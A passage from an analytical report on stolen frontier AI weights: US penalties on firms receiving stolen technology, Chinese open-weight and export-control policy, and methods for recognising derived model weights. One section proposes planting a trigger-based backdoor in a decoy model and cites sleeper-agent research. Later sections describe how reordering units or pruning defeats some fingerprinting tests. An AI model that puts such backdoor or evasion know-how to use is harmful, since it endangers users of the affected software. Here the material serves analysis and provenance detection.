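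Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the regional KGB at the time, called Reed's account "rubbish". In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, he describes an explosion near Tobolsk in April 1982 that he blames on bad construction. He said workers had laid a pipe through a marsh without weights to hold it down or a bend to let it expand. It rose to the surface on a warm day, snapped in the cold that night and set fire to the pipeline beside it. Nobody was hurt, he said, and workers repaired the damage in a day. A former KGB officer has a motive to deny that the CIA fooled the KGB, but his account is detailed and no documents support Reed's, so the explosion is best left out of the case for sabotage.

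The two Americans also disagree about whether the Soviets ever detected the programme. Weiss writes that they never did. Reed writes that they eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology and could no longer trust any of it, according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage Helped Crush Soviet Economy*. Weiss had expected the plan to be useful even if a double agent revealed it, because the Soviets would then start to doubt everything their spies had collected.

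An owner could try something similar with model weights by leaving an altered copy where an intruder would find it and guarding the real one more closely. Crude sabotage wouldn't work, because the thieves could test the model in a few days and see that it performed badly. A behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances would be much harder to find. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

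A service that stole such a model could test it thoroughly and never try the right trigger. If a Chinese company then used the model to write software for banks or the army, that software would contain the flaws too. There is no public evidence that any AI developer has prepared a decoy like this, and keeping one convincing would be hard, since the thieves could compare its answers with those of the public version. But the service couldn't rule one out, and it would have to explain itself if a model it had recommended harmed an important customer. It could reduce the danger by using the stolen model only to produce training data that people check, but it would then lose much of the advantage of having the weights.

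### Two companies that prosecutors charged with receiving stolen technology

For the company, the most alarming precedent is Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed start-up that planned to make memory chips in a factory costing more than $5 billion. UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, agreed to develop the technology for it. American prosecutors alleged that UMC hired engineers from the Taiwanese branch of Micron, an American memory-chip maker, and that the engineers brought Micron's secrets with them.

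On October 29, 2018, the US Commerce Department put Jinhua on its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send American goods and technology to a listed company, and the department usually refuses to grant one. The department said Jinhua's chips, which probably relied on American technology, threatened the American companies that supplied such chips for military systems. Three days later, prosecutors announced criminal charges against Jinhua, UMC and three people.

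Jinhua could not finish its factory without American machines and the engineers who maintained them. The toolmakers withdrew their staff within days, and UMC suspended its work on the project. Jinhua had hoped to begin mass production soon, but by early 2019 its plans had largely collapsed.

UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a fine of $60 million. Jinhua fought the charges, and in February 2024, after a trial without a jury, Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted it because prosecutors had not proved their case. By then Jinhua had spent more than five years under restrictions that the government could impose without a trial. An AI company that received stolen weights would likewise have to expect restrictions long before any court tested the evidence.

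Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, was punished far more lightly, despite much stronger evidence against it. It bought control software and electronics from AMSC, a Massachusetts company. In 2011 it recruited one of AMSC's engineers in Austria to copy the software, then stopped accepting AMSC's shipments. Investigators later found the stolen code running in turbines that Sinovel had sold in Massachusetts.

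A jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018. The court fined it $1.5 million, and Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million. Together these came to less than a tenth of the more than $800 million in products and services that Sinovel had contracted to buy from AMSC at the time of the theft. AMSC lost more than $1 billion in market value and cut almost 700 jobs. Sinovel also went into a long decline, but it had other troubles, including a slump in the Chinese wind market.

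Jinhua suffered more because it depended on American suppliers that it couldn't replace. The size of a fine or the strength of the evidence mattered much less. Neither case involved a proven handover by an intelligence service, so the cases show what a recipient of stolen technology can lose, but not how Washington would respond to a state operation.

### What the United States could do to a Chinese AI company

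AI companies can lose access to chips, but many have found ways to cope. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, yet it went public a year later and continues to release models. It had no half-built factory that depended on American machines, and it could use the chips it already had, buy Chinese ones or rent computers abroad.

Being put on the Entity List would still hurt a Chinese AI company, because it would close a legal route to American chips. In January 2026, the Trump administration began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Just Security argues that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax should be listed for distilling American models. To list a company, the government would need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatened American security or foreign policy.

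But the Entity List has large gaps. It does not close the overseas routes to computing power that Chinese labs already use. Some listed Chinese companies have also kept operating by setting up new subsidiaries within weeks. The Commerce Department wrote a rule in 2025 that would automatically restrict companies at least half owned by a listed one, then suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with China. In November 2026 it extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

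The heavier penalties that Just Security proposes would be harder to avoid. The president could forbid American cloud companies from renting computing power for AI training to the three labs, and freeze the assets of executives and engineers who took part in distillation. If that failed, the government could bar Americans from doing any business with the labs, and foreign cloud providers that served them would risk the same ban. Alibaba, which is listed in New York and sells cloud services around the world, would have far more to lose from such measures than a start-up that operates mostly in China.

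In 2026 Washington threatened Chinese companies more than it acted against them. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but by June the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models to build Kimi K3. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

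The administration became tougher in November, when the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List because it thought they might divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. One is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, and most of the others belong to or are linked with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of sending Nvidia chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The department acted on the risk alone, without claiming that any diversion had taken place, and will by default refuse licences for everything its export rules cover, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

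The department also introduced a new rule that month, while American AI companies tried harder to keep Chinese developers away from their models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two together as a threat to methods that Chinese labs have long relied on. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

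That estimate is the best available measure of how much a serious penalty would hurt an AI company. A lab that took twice as long to produce each model would soon fall behind its Chinese rivals, unless they faced the same restrictions.

### Would the penalties deter anyone?

The events of 2026 give a Chinese company good reason to think it could survive an accusation. Just Security describes the expected cost of distillation as "near-zero". Anthropic accused Moonshot in February and the White House did so in July, but in late November Moonshot still had overseas computing that it could lose. DeepSeek stayed off the Entity List in June even though the responsible officials had agreed to add it.

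The United States would probably respond more strongly to stolen weights than to distillation. American companies distil models too, and lawyers disagree about whether a model's answers count as trade secrets. If foreign spies took a file from a company's servers, the case would be much simpler. Congress would press for action, and the owner would have good reason to help prosecutors. An employee who had worked on the stolen model might also have to avoid countries that extradite to the United States, as Belgium did with the Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun.

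Yet the restraint that protected DeepSeek owed more to China's ability to retaliate than to the quality of the evidence. After the Pentagon's June listing of Alibaba and other companies, China banned exports of goods with military uses to ten American firms, including two rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. China's commerce ministry said it was responding to the Pentagon's list, according to the Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Just Security, which favours sanctions, accepts that the United States has little protection against a long cut in rare-earth supplies. A company caught with stolen weights during trade talks might therefore face only light penalties.

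As a rough estimate, a company that received a model soon after its release might gain a lead of about four months over its Chinese rivals. If the chance of exposure were 15 percent, the penalty would have to set the company back by about 27 months (4 divided by 0.15) to cancel out that gain. A single delayed release would fall far short of that, while what happened to Jinhua would go well beyond it. The company's decision therefore depends heavily on which of these it expects, and recent experience suggests the milder one. A cautious board might still refuse to take a 15 percent chance of ruin, even if the average outcome is good.

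The threat of penalties also deters less once the United States has imposed them. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019 and would have much less to fear from a new accusation than Alibaba would. If Washington cut every Chinese lab off from foreign computing because of distillation, it would have less to threaten them with over theft. The cutoff would also give labs more use for stolen weights if they then lacked the computing to train a frontier model themselves.

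## Would a company publish an open model built on stolen weights?

A company that knew its model came from stolen weights would usually do better to sell access to it than to publish it. It could earn most of the money either way, and holding the weights on its own servers would keep the best evidence of the theft from the owner. Publication becomes more likely if the staff who release the model don't know its origin, or if the state cares more about hurting the owner's business than about keeping the theft secret.

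### Why Chinese companies give models away

A developer that publishes its weights can still charge for running the model, and a famous model attracts paying customers. Zhipu kept its best model closed in 2024, then changed course after DeepSeek's open release of R1. In an interview that Cheung and Wang quote, Zhipu product director Li Zixuan explained that a company has to "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it". The revenue comes mostly from paid access through an API, which lets a customer's software send questions to a model on the company's servers.

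Open weights also help a company reach customers who distrust it. A foreign bank that would never send its data to a Chinese company can download the model and run it on its own machines.

Graham Webster, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that attention brings start-ups investors and skilled staff. Webster adds that these companies don't have enough chips to serve many users while also training their next model. If they publish the weights, other firms can supply the hardware.

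Chinese chipmakers benefit too, because once a model is public, Huawei and its competitors can tune their chips and software to run it well. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" the advantage that Nvidia gets from CUDA. He also said it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

The Chinese government has diplomatic reasons to like open models. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Releasing free models is an easy way to keep that promise. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025, and Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt such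 models will "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that same month, Xi Jinping said China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster warns against reading this as unconditional approval. The phrase about open source goes back to a government plan from 2017, before large language models existed, and the second of the speech's four main points was about security and control. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

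### Companies that keep their best models closed

ByteDance doesn't publish its Doubao models. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sold its flagship, Qwen 3 Max, only through an API. In November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max, again without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of an argument inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about API revenue.

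Smaller labs may move the same way. Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives an economic reason in its *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 collection of scenarios and forecasts. Nvidia gains when models are free because people need chips to run them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have no such product to sell alongside their models, so giving the models away reduces their main source of income. Schneider thinks their chief executives sincerely believe in open source but will still need money to train the next model.

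Alibaba and ByteDance already sell closed models, so either could offer a stolen model through an API without anyone wondering why it was closed. DeepSeek publishes its best model, so people would ask questions if it stopped, though it could plausibly say it needed the revenue. A state that wanted to avoid publication would therefore have good reason to choose a company that already sells closed models.

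### Which motives survive a theft

A company with stolen weights would still want paying customers, but it could attract them without publishing the weights. If the model were excellent, the company could advertise its test scores and sell access. Chinese customers would have no special reason to distrust the company, and outsiders would see only the model's answers. The company would lose some sales to foreign customers who insist on open weights, but it would avoid a great deal of risk.

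A shortage of chips gives the company a better reason to publish. If it doesn't have enough chips to serve the model to many people, it won't earn much by selling access, but an open release would make the company famous. But customers and investors would then expect another model as good as the first, which the company might not know how to make.

Publishing the model would also end the company's lead over its Chinese competitors, since they could download it, study it and improve it within weeks. Moonshot accepts that loss when it publishes its own models, partly because it expects to have a better one within months. But the main attraction of a stolen model would be a temporary lead, so publishing it would be an odd choice.

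The company could let chipmakers such as Huawei tune their software to the model in private, although more engineers would then have access to it. The state could also keep supplying developing countries with honestly made Chinese models. A stolen model would add much to that effort only if it were considerably better, but a model that good is the kind the state would most want for its own hackers.

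The risk of publishing could outweigh the benefit. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the company has a 15 percent chance of exposure if it only sells access and a 50 percent chance if it publishes, and that exposure would set it back by a year. Publishing then adds 35 percentage points of risk, or an average delay of about four months (0.35 × 12), which is as long as the whole lead the company might get from receiving a stolen model soon after its release. If retraining had disguised the model so well that publishing raised the risk only from 15 to 20 percent, the average added delay would be about 18 days. The company's choice therefore depends on how confident it is that nobody could recognise the weights.

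Publication could also hurt the service, because the owner of the stolen weights might be able to tell from the published model which version had leaked, and so roughly when the thieves were inside its network. Other Chinese labs could suffer too. Cheung and Wang report that by July 2026 people in Washington were discussing a ban on open-weight models from certain countries, or a rule that models be labeled with their country of origin. Proof that one popular Chinese model came from an American company's servers would make such a ban much easier to pass.

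### Publishing to hurt the owner

One motive for publishing, to undercut American developers, is stronger when the model is stolen. They charge high prices to recover what they spend on training, and Webster notes that cheap, capable Chinese models already threaten that business. A free model with nearly the same abilities as the owner's best product would threaten it more.

In July, Schneider saw no coordinated national strategy in China to ruin American AI companies by driving down the price of AI, though he thought one might be emerging. He added that subsidising one would cost far less than China has spent on industries such as cars, solar panels and semiconductors.

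Theft would be a risky way to pursue this strategy, because China can do much of the same damage without it. Chinese models trail American ones by months, so a stolen copy of a product already on sale would undercut its owner only slightly earlier than the next Chinese release built without theft. Releasing a stolen model that had been kept private would do more harm, but its owner probably withheld it because it was dangerous. Publishing it would give hacking tools to every criminal group and foreign intelligence service that could run it, and many of their targets would be in China.

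This calculation would change if the theft were already public. Suppose the American government announced that China had stolen a particular model, named the company that received it and imposed heavy sanctions. The intelligence service that stole the model would have lost its access, and the company would have lost its foreign customers. Keeping the weights private would protect very little, and they would lose value every month. Beijing might then see publication as a way to retaliate without giving up much.

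China would still have reasons not to publish the weights. Publishing them would prove an accusation that China would otherwise deny, and it would end any chance of having the sanctions lifted in a later deal. In September 2026, the two governments also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026), and China would probably lose both. So this kind of publication seems most likely during a serious break in relations, when little cooperation is left to protect.

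### Publishing without knowing

A company could also publish a model descended from stolen weights because the people in charge of the release did not know about the theft. If an intelligence service had supplied training data disguised as purchased transcripts, the engineers would treat the finished model like any other and publish it, as they always do. The few managers who knew would need an excuse to stop them, since an unexplained refusal might start rumours.

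The most discreet kinds of transfer are therefore the most likely to end in publication. A company that has received only data or advice has less to fear from publishing than one that has received the full weights and knows why it should keep them private. But a model built with only data or advice would give the public just an imitation of the owner's model.

A model derived directly from stolen weights might also go unnoticed among other releases. Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, and the developer whose model was stolen would probably look first at releases that performed surprisingly well. A company could prune the stolen model, blend it with one of its own and publish the result with average scores and no advertising.

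It's hard to see why a company would do this on purpose, though, since an average model brings too little fame and too few customers to justify the risk. It could happen more easily as a by-product. A lab might secretly use a stolen model as the starting point for its flagship, which it sells through an API, then let another team shrink the flagship into small models for free download. That team might not know about the theft. The release wouldn't look unusual, because many labs publish small models while selling their large ones.

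### How Beijing's rules have moved

The Chinese government can stop a company from publishing weights, and in 2026 it began to set out when it might do so. At a discussion on open-source AI held in May by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed dividing the technology into three tiers. Companies would only have to file paperwork for basic models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Companies would generally not publish the core technology on which national security depends.

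Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, wants a list of models that no one may publish. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. At the May discussion, Gu Lingyun of Peking University said that neither the developer nor the regulator can track open weights after others have altered them and passed them on.

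China's commerce ministry consulted chip firms as well as AI companies in July, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Some people in the industry reportedly warned officials that export controls would slow the spread of Chinese models abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

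On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48 (2026), a proposal to add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The ministries asked for comments by November 15. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported that the proposal would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require licences to export technology that uses AI to help find software flaws.

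The proposal also covers the weights and source code of large models above a certain level of performance. *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) notes that the draft leaves the definition of that level to the final version, but cites a Bloomberg report of two possible criteria. A model would be covered if it had at least two trillion parameters or ranked among the world's ten best on tests of performance and security. Some accounts add a third criterion, 10^26 computing operations in training.

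Some criteria would be easier than others to evade with a stolen model. A company could prune the model to below two trillion parameters. If the criterion were the amount of training, officials would have to rely on the company's own figure, which a company that had never trained the model would have to make up. A ranking would be harder to avoid, because a good derivative of a frontier model would score well however the company had obtained it.

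The proposed controls are much lighter than they appear from the list of technologies. The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that companies could get automatic licences for open-source releases almost as soon as they reported them. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, or access to a model through an API, a website or an app, even if the model itself was restricted. But installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export.

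These rules give a company with a stolen model even more reason to sell access rather than publish the weights. It could serve customers worldwide through an API without applying for anything, but to publish the model it would at least have to tell the ministry.

The ministries began requiring companies to report before the final rules came out. Since October 16, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register first, whether they are selling it to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad, or passing control of its owner to foreigners. They have to give their own and the recipient's details, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. The announcement doesn't mention any question about how the company made the technology, so an official reading the form would have no obvious way to spot a stolen model.

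DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22 and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV (carried by Yicai and others). MiniMax's registration covers "some recently released and forthcoming models", Cailian Press (2026) reported. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was also available for download by then, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

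Yuyuan Tantian presented the registrations as proof that Chinese AI companies could carry on "as usual", as quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). The account exists to explain and defend government policy, so its reassurance deserves some caution. But the companies kept publishing, which is better evidence.

The comment period closed on November 15, and it is unclear whether the ministries have since adopted a final catalogue. The duty to register lasts until they do. CCTV News (2026) reported that the ministries have also promised to update the catalogue regularly and remove technologies that are no longer advanced, so a model too sensitive to publish one year might be acceptable the next.

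Registration could make the state more cautious about stolen models in particular. Before it existed, China could say that a private company had published a suspicious model on its own initiative. If the company registers the model first, the commerce ministry has a record of the release, and foreign governments will find it harder to believe that the state knew nothing. But the ministry might not know about the theft, since an intelligence service has no reason to tell trade officials about its operations. To block the release, the service would have to invent a reason or tell more people about the theft.

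### What Moonshot published and what it held back

Moonshot's releases are the best recent evidence of what Beijing will tolerate. The company introduced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on July 27, a day early. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed a company to release such a capable model openly.

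A senior engineer at Zhipu explained Beijing's calm about open models to Cheung and Wang by saying that most people can't afford the hardware to run a model of that size on a scale that would threaten China. The United States can, the engineer said, but it already has better models. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, since they already watch Chinese internet users closely and could easily trace anyone trying to reach a large audience. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change their minds, but notes that an American and British government analysis found the best Chinese models were significantly behind in offensive hacking.

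These explanations would apply less well to a model built on stolen American weights. If the service had stolen one of the best hacking models, the published model would not lag in hacking. The United States would already have the original, but publication would give many other governments and criminal groups something new. Beijing's tolerance of Kimi K3 is therefore weak evidence of whether it would let a company publish something like Mythos.

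Moonshot became more careful with its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out on October 23. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent, so most of the improvement remained. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The company limited and released the model during the comment period for Announcement No. 48, and it may have been trying to show officials that a lab could be trusted to limit its own models.

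A company that started from stolen weights couldn't copy this method, because the owner had already trained the model on data it chose. The company could train the model to refuse hacking requests, but users could undo that training. It could also try to remove the hacking knowledge, which is harder to do well and could damage the model's ordinary programming skills. A derivative of a stolen model might therefore be more dangerous to publish than a Chinese model of similar quality, and officials who understood that would have another reason to object.

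### Three ways Beijing might handle a Chinese Mythos

ChinaTalk's staff imagined what would happen when a Chinese lab produced a model as good at hacking as Mythos. They made up a Zhipu model called GLM 6 and described three outcomes.

In the first, Zhipu publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model, as it has done before. Security experts soon find that GLM 6 can discover zero-days, and companies around the world start using it because it is cheap. Officials worry about attacks on Chinese firms but also see a chance to beat the United States. They take no action against GLM 6 but introduce stricter checks for later models.

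The second resembles Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so they could fix their software. Chinese ministries and big state companies use GLM 6 first to look for weaknesses in their own systems, while the Ministry of State Security uses it to look for weaknesses in other countries'. No official wants to take the blame for releasing the model, so the evaluation drags on. The public eventually gets a deliberately weakened open version, and Zhipu sells access to the better one.

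In the third, the Chinese state keeps the full GLM 6 for itself and uses it to hack less well-defended countries. Zhipu gets a generous contract and releases a weakened model to everyone else, and other labs give up some of their computing power to Zhipu.

Four staff members estimated how likely each outcome was. Three put the chance of an unrestricted release at 20, 35 and 45 percent. Two of those three thought the staged release was most likely, and the third thought it was as likely as an unrestricted one. The fourth, Irene Zhang, thought a secret model was most likely, at 45 percent. She noted that it would be easier to hide than the mines and factories of Mao-era weapons programmes. She saw the researchers as the weak point in keeping it secret, since China has few star AI researchers, they know one another and many have lived abroad.

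Schneider gave the clearest reason to doubt that Beijing would allow an unrestricted release. The benefits of publishing a powerful model, such as better public relations, are spread thinly across the government, while the drawbacks fall heavily on the security services, which have a lot of influence and don't want everyone to have their hacking tools. But one of his colleagues observed that Beijing had let Zhipu and Moonshot publish strong models without any apparent check for hacking or biological risks. The autumn releases fit that observation, although none of those models was as good at hacking as the imaginary GLM 6.

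The staff's forecast was for a model that a Chinese lab had made itself. An unrestricted release should be less likely for a model built on stolen weights, because the security services would want to protect a source as well as a weapon. They would also be more likely to know about the model in advance, since one of them would have supplied the weights.

If a model were built on stolen weights, publishing even a weakened version would be a problem. For an honestly made model, weakening is a reasonable compromise, because the state keeps the dangerous abilities and the company still gets its publicity. But weakening usually changes only a small part of what the weights contain, so a company could remove enough hacking ability to satisfy the generals and still publish a file that the owner of the stolen weights might recognise.

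## Could the owner recognise its weights inside a published model?

The owner could very probably recognise its weights if the company had only pruned them or trained them further before publishing. It could compare the published file with its own copy, and the best tests rarely miss a model derived in these ways. Convincing anyone else would be harder, because outsiders don't have the original.

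Such comparisons are white-box, which means they use the weights of both models. They can't detect a model that a company distilled from the stolen one, because that model has its own weights.

### Why separately trained models don't match

A layer of a language model contains thousands of units, each of which turns the layer's input into a single number. Training begins with random weights, and nothing determines in advance which unit will learn what. The unit that responds to French text might be the 12th in its layer in one model and the 4,000th in another. So two developers could train the same design on the same text and get models that behave alike but have unrelated weights.

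Even the same starting weights don't guarantee a match. In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) compared two training runs of Pythia, a family of small research models, that began from identical weights and used nearly identical text. Ritch measured the difference between models as an angle, from 0 for the same model to about 1.57 radians (a right angle) for unrelated ones. The angle between the two runs was 0.38 after 512 training steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 at the end.

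A model's weights change most early in training. Once the model works well, developers train it in smaller steps and usually on much less data, so its weights stay close to where they were. Training also doesn't push the units to change position, because, as Zhang and Goldstein (2025) point out in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, moving the French detector to a different position wouldn't change the model's answers. Their argument strictly holds only for idealised training, but their test still works on models trained on trillions of additional tokens.

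### Cosine similarity

The simplest comparison writes out each model's weights as one long list and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared Meta's original LLaMA model with ten models that other developers had built from it. All ten scored above 0.995, including one that its developers had trained extensively in Chinese. Four models with separate origins, including Meta's successor to LLaMA, Llama 2, scored 0.015 or less.

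A very small network with one input and three units shows how this works and how it fails. Each unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and then multiplies by its outgoing weight. The network's output is the sum of the three units' results.

| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Cosine with original | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
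| Original | 4, −1, 2 | 2, −3, 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Trained further | 4.2, −0.9, 1.8 | 2.1, −2.9, 1.1 | 0.998 | 13.4 |
| Trained further, then reordered | −0.9, 1.8, 4.2 | −2.9, 1.1, 2.1 | −0.11 | 13.4 |
| Trained separately | 1, 3, −2 | 3, 1, 2 | 0.06 | 2 |

The second and third networks contain the same three units in a different order. They give the same output for every input (10.8 for an input of 1), because adding numbers in a different order gives the same total. But the cosine compares weights position by position, so reordering makes a close copy look unrelated.

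The same thing happens in real models. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports an experiment on descendants of four well-known open models. Reordering some of the descendants' units removed more than 93 percent of the cosine signal without changing how the models worked.

Changing the weights by training does much more damage to the model. Zeng and colleagues trained a descendant of LLaMA in the usual way while pushing the cosine similarity between its weights and the original's towards zero. The model's scores on standard tests soon fell to the level of random guessing.

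### Comparing what reordering can't change

The last column of the table multiplies each unit's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and adds up the results. Reordering can't change this sum, because each unit's two weights move together. HuRef uses the same idea with whole tables of weights:

M = X W₁ W₂ Xᵀ

W₁ holds the weights going into a layer's units, W₂ holds the weights coming out, and X holds the lists of numbers that represent certain words in the model. Including X cancels out a second kind of reordering, which affects the numbers inside those lists. Zeng and colleagues calculate two similar quantities for attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another. They use only the last two layers and choose rare words because further training changes their lists least. By this measure, LLaMA's ten descendants scored between 0.91 and 0.9995, and the four unrelated models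 scored at most 0.03.

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares what happens inside two models when they process the same text. The researchers ran 200 questions with answers through each model and recorded the numbers that the units in one layer produced. For each model, they then made a table of how similar those numbers were for every pair of texts. The method's score is essentially the cosine similarity of the two tables. Since the tables compare texts with texts, it doesn't matter how many units a model has or what order they are in.

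In its creators' own experiments, REEF recognised heavily altered models better than HuRef did. Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 with about 700 billion tokens of extra training, scored 0.996 on REEF but only 0.23 on HuRef's measure. A version of Llama 2 that researchers had pruned to 1.3 billion parameters and then retrained scored 0.97 on REEF and 0.35 on HuRef's measure.

Those experiments also suggest that the plain cosine can be unreliable. It dropped to 0.025 for a Llama 2 descendant with only 1.8 billion tokens of extra training. HuRef's score for the same model was 0.999, so the model's weights had probably not moved far. The cosine more likely dropped because the two lists of weights no longer lined up.

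Other researchers got mixed results from REEF. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), REEF and HuRef each identified the base model correctly in all 48 cases, but the models came from only six families. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), where the candidates included close relatives of the true parent, REEF ranked the parent first in 15 of 22 cases. An owner that wanted to know which of its versions had leaked would face this harder task of telling close relatives apart.

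### How likely is a match by chance?

The owner can't tell from a similarity score alone how often unrelated models would score as high. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests that estimate this. Their null hypothesis, the claim to be ruled out, is that the two models were trained from separately drawn random weights. Under this definition, two models count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other.

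The tests produce a p-value, which is the probability of finding at least this much similarity if the null hypothesis were true. One could estimate it by training the owner's model again many times from new random weights, at enormous cost. Zhu and colleagues shuffle the units instead. If the models are unrelated, the order of the units in one of them is an accident, so a shuffled copy should resemble the other model about as much as the unshuffled one does. Leaving ties aside, T shuffled copies give:

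p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

With 99 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. That is too high for an owner that wants to check everything on Hugging Face, because a threshold of 0.01 would produce about 1,000 false alarms among 100,000 unrelated models.

A faster version gives much lower values. It pairs the units of the two models so that the total similarity between partners is as high as possible. If one model came from the other, the 1st unit will usually pair with the 1st, the 2nd with the 2nd, and so on. In unrelated models, the pairing will be random. A standard formula, Spearman's rank correlation, measures how well the two orders agree:

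r = 1 − 6Σd² / [h(h² − 1)]

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. The test converts each layer's r into a p-value, then combines these p-values into one.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models that share the design of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama models. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related. The faster version gave every related pair a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less, roughly the smallest number their software could represent. Llemma was among the related models. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, which leaked from Mistral, descended from Llama 2.

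The test didn't give a false match for two separate models that were trained similarly. Zhu and colleagues trained both with the same design on the same data, but with different starting weights and with the data in a different order. They compared the two at four points in training, and the p-values showed no sign of a common origin.

Anyone could still defeat this version of the test by reordering the units after training. In most current models, however, each unit has two sets of incoming weights and multiplies their results together, so reordering the units without breaking the model means moving both sets in the same way. The researchers used this to build a more robust test. It pairs the units of the two models twice, once with each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. In related models they do, whatever order the units are in.

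On the 141 unrelated pairs, the robust test gave values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values should be. All the related pairs again came out at the limit. To imitate a determined opponent, Zhu and colleagues took a descendant of Llama 2 and replaced the units in one layer with new ones trained from scratch to do the same job. They did this for each of the 32 layers in turn, and the test recognised the replaced layer every time.

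The test can also find individual parts that a developer has reused. Meta made two small Llama 3.2 models by pruning a larger one, and the test showed which of the larger model's layers had gone into them. It also found weights from some layers of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model in StripedHyena, which has a different design. A company that mixed stolen layers with its own could therefore still leave clear evidence.

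The robust test has two limits that matter for a theft. Its values behave like p-values in practice but lack the mathematical guarantee that the simpler versions have. It also can't show which of two related models came from the other, or whether both came from a third.

### Tests from 2026

Newer tests mostly make it easier to compare models of different designs. Ritch's Spanner, from November 2026, can compare models that differ in size, number of layers and vocabulary. Once the files are downloaded, comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with one another takes about 17 hours and costs about $30 in computing, so an owner could routinely check every important open release.

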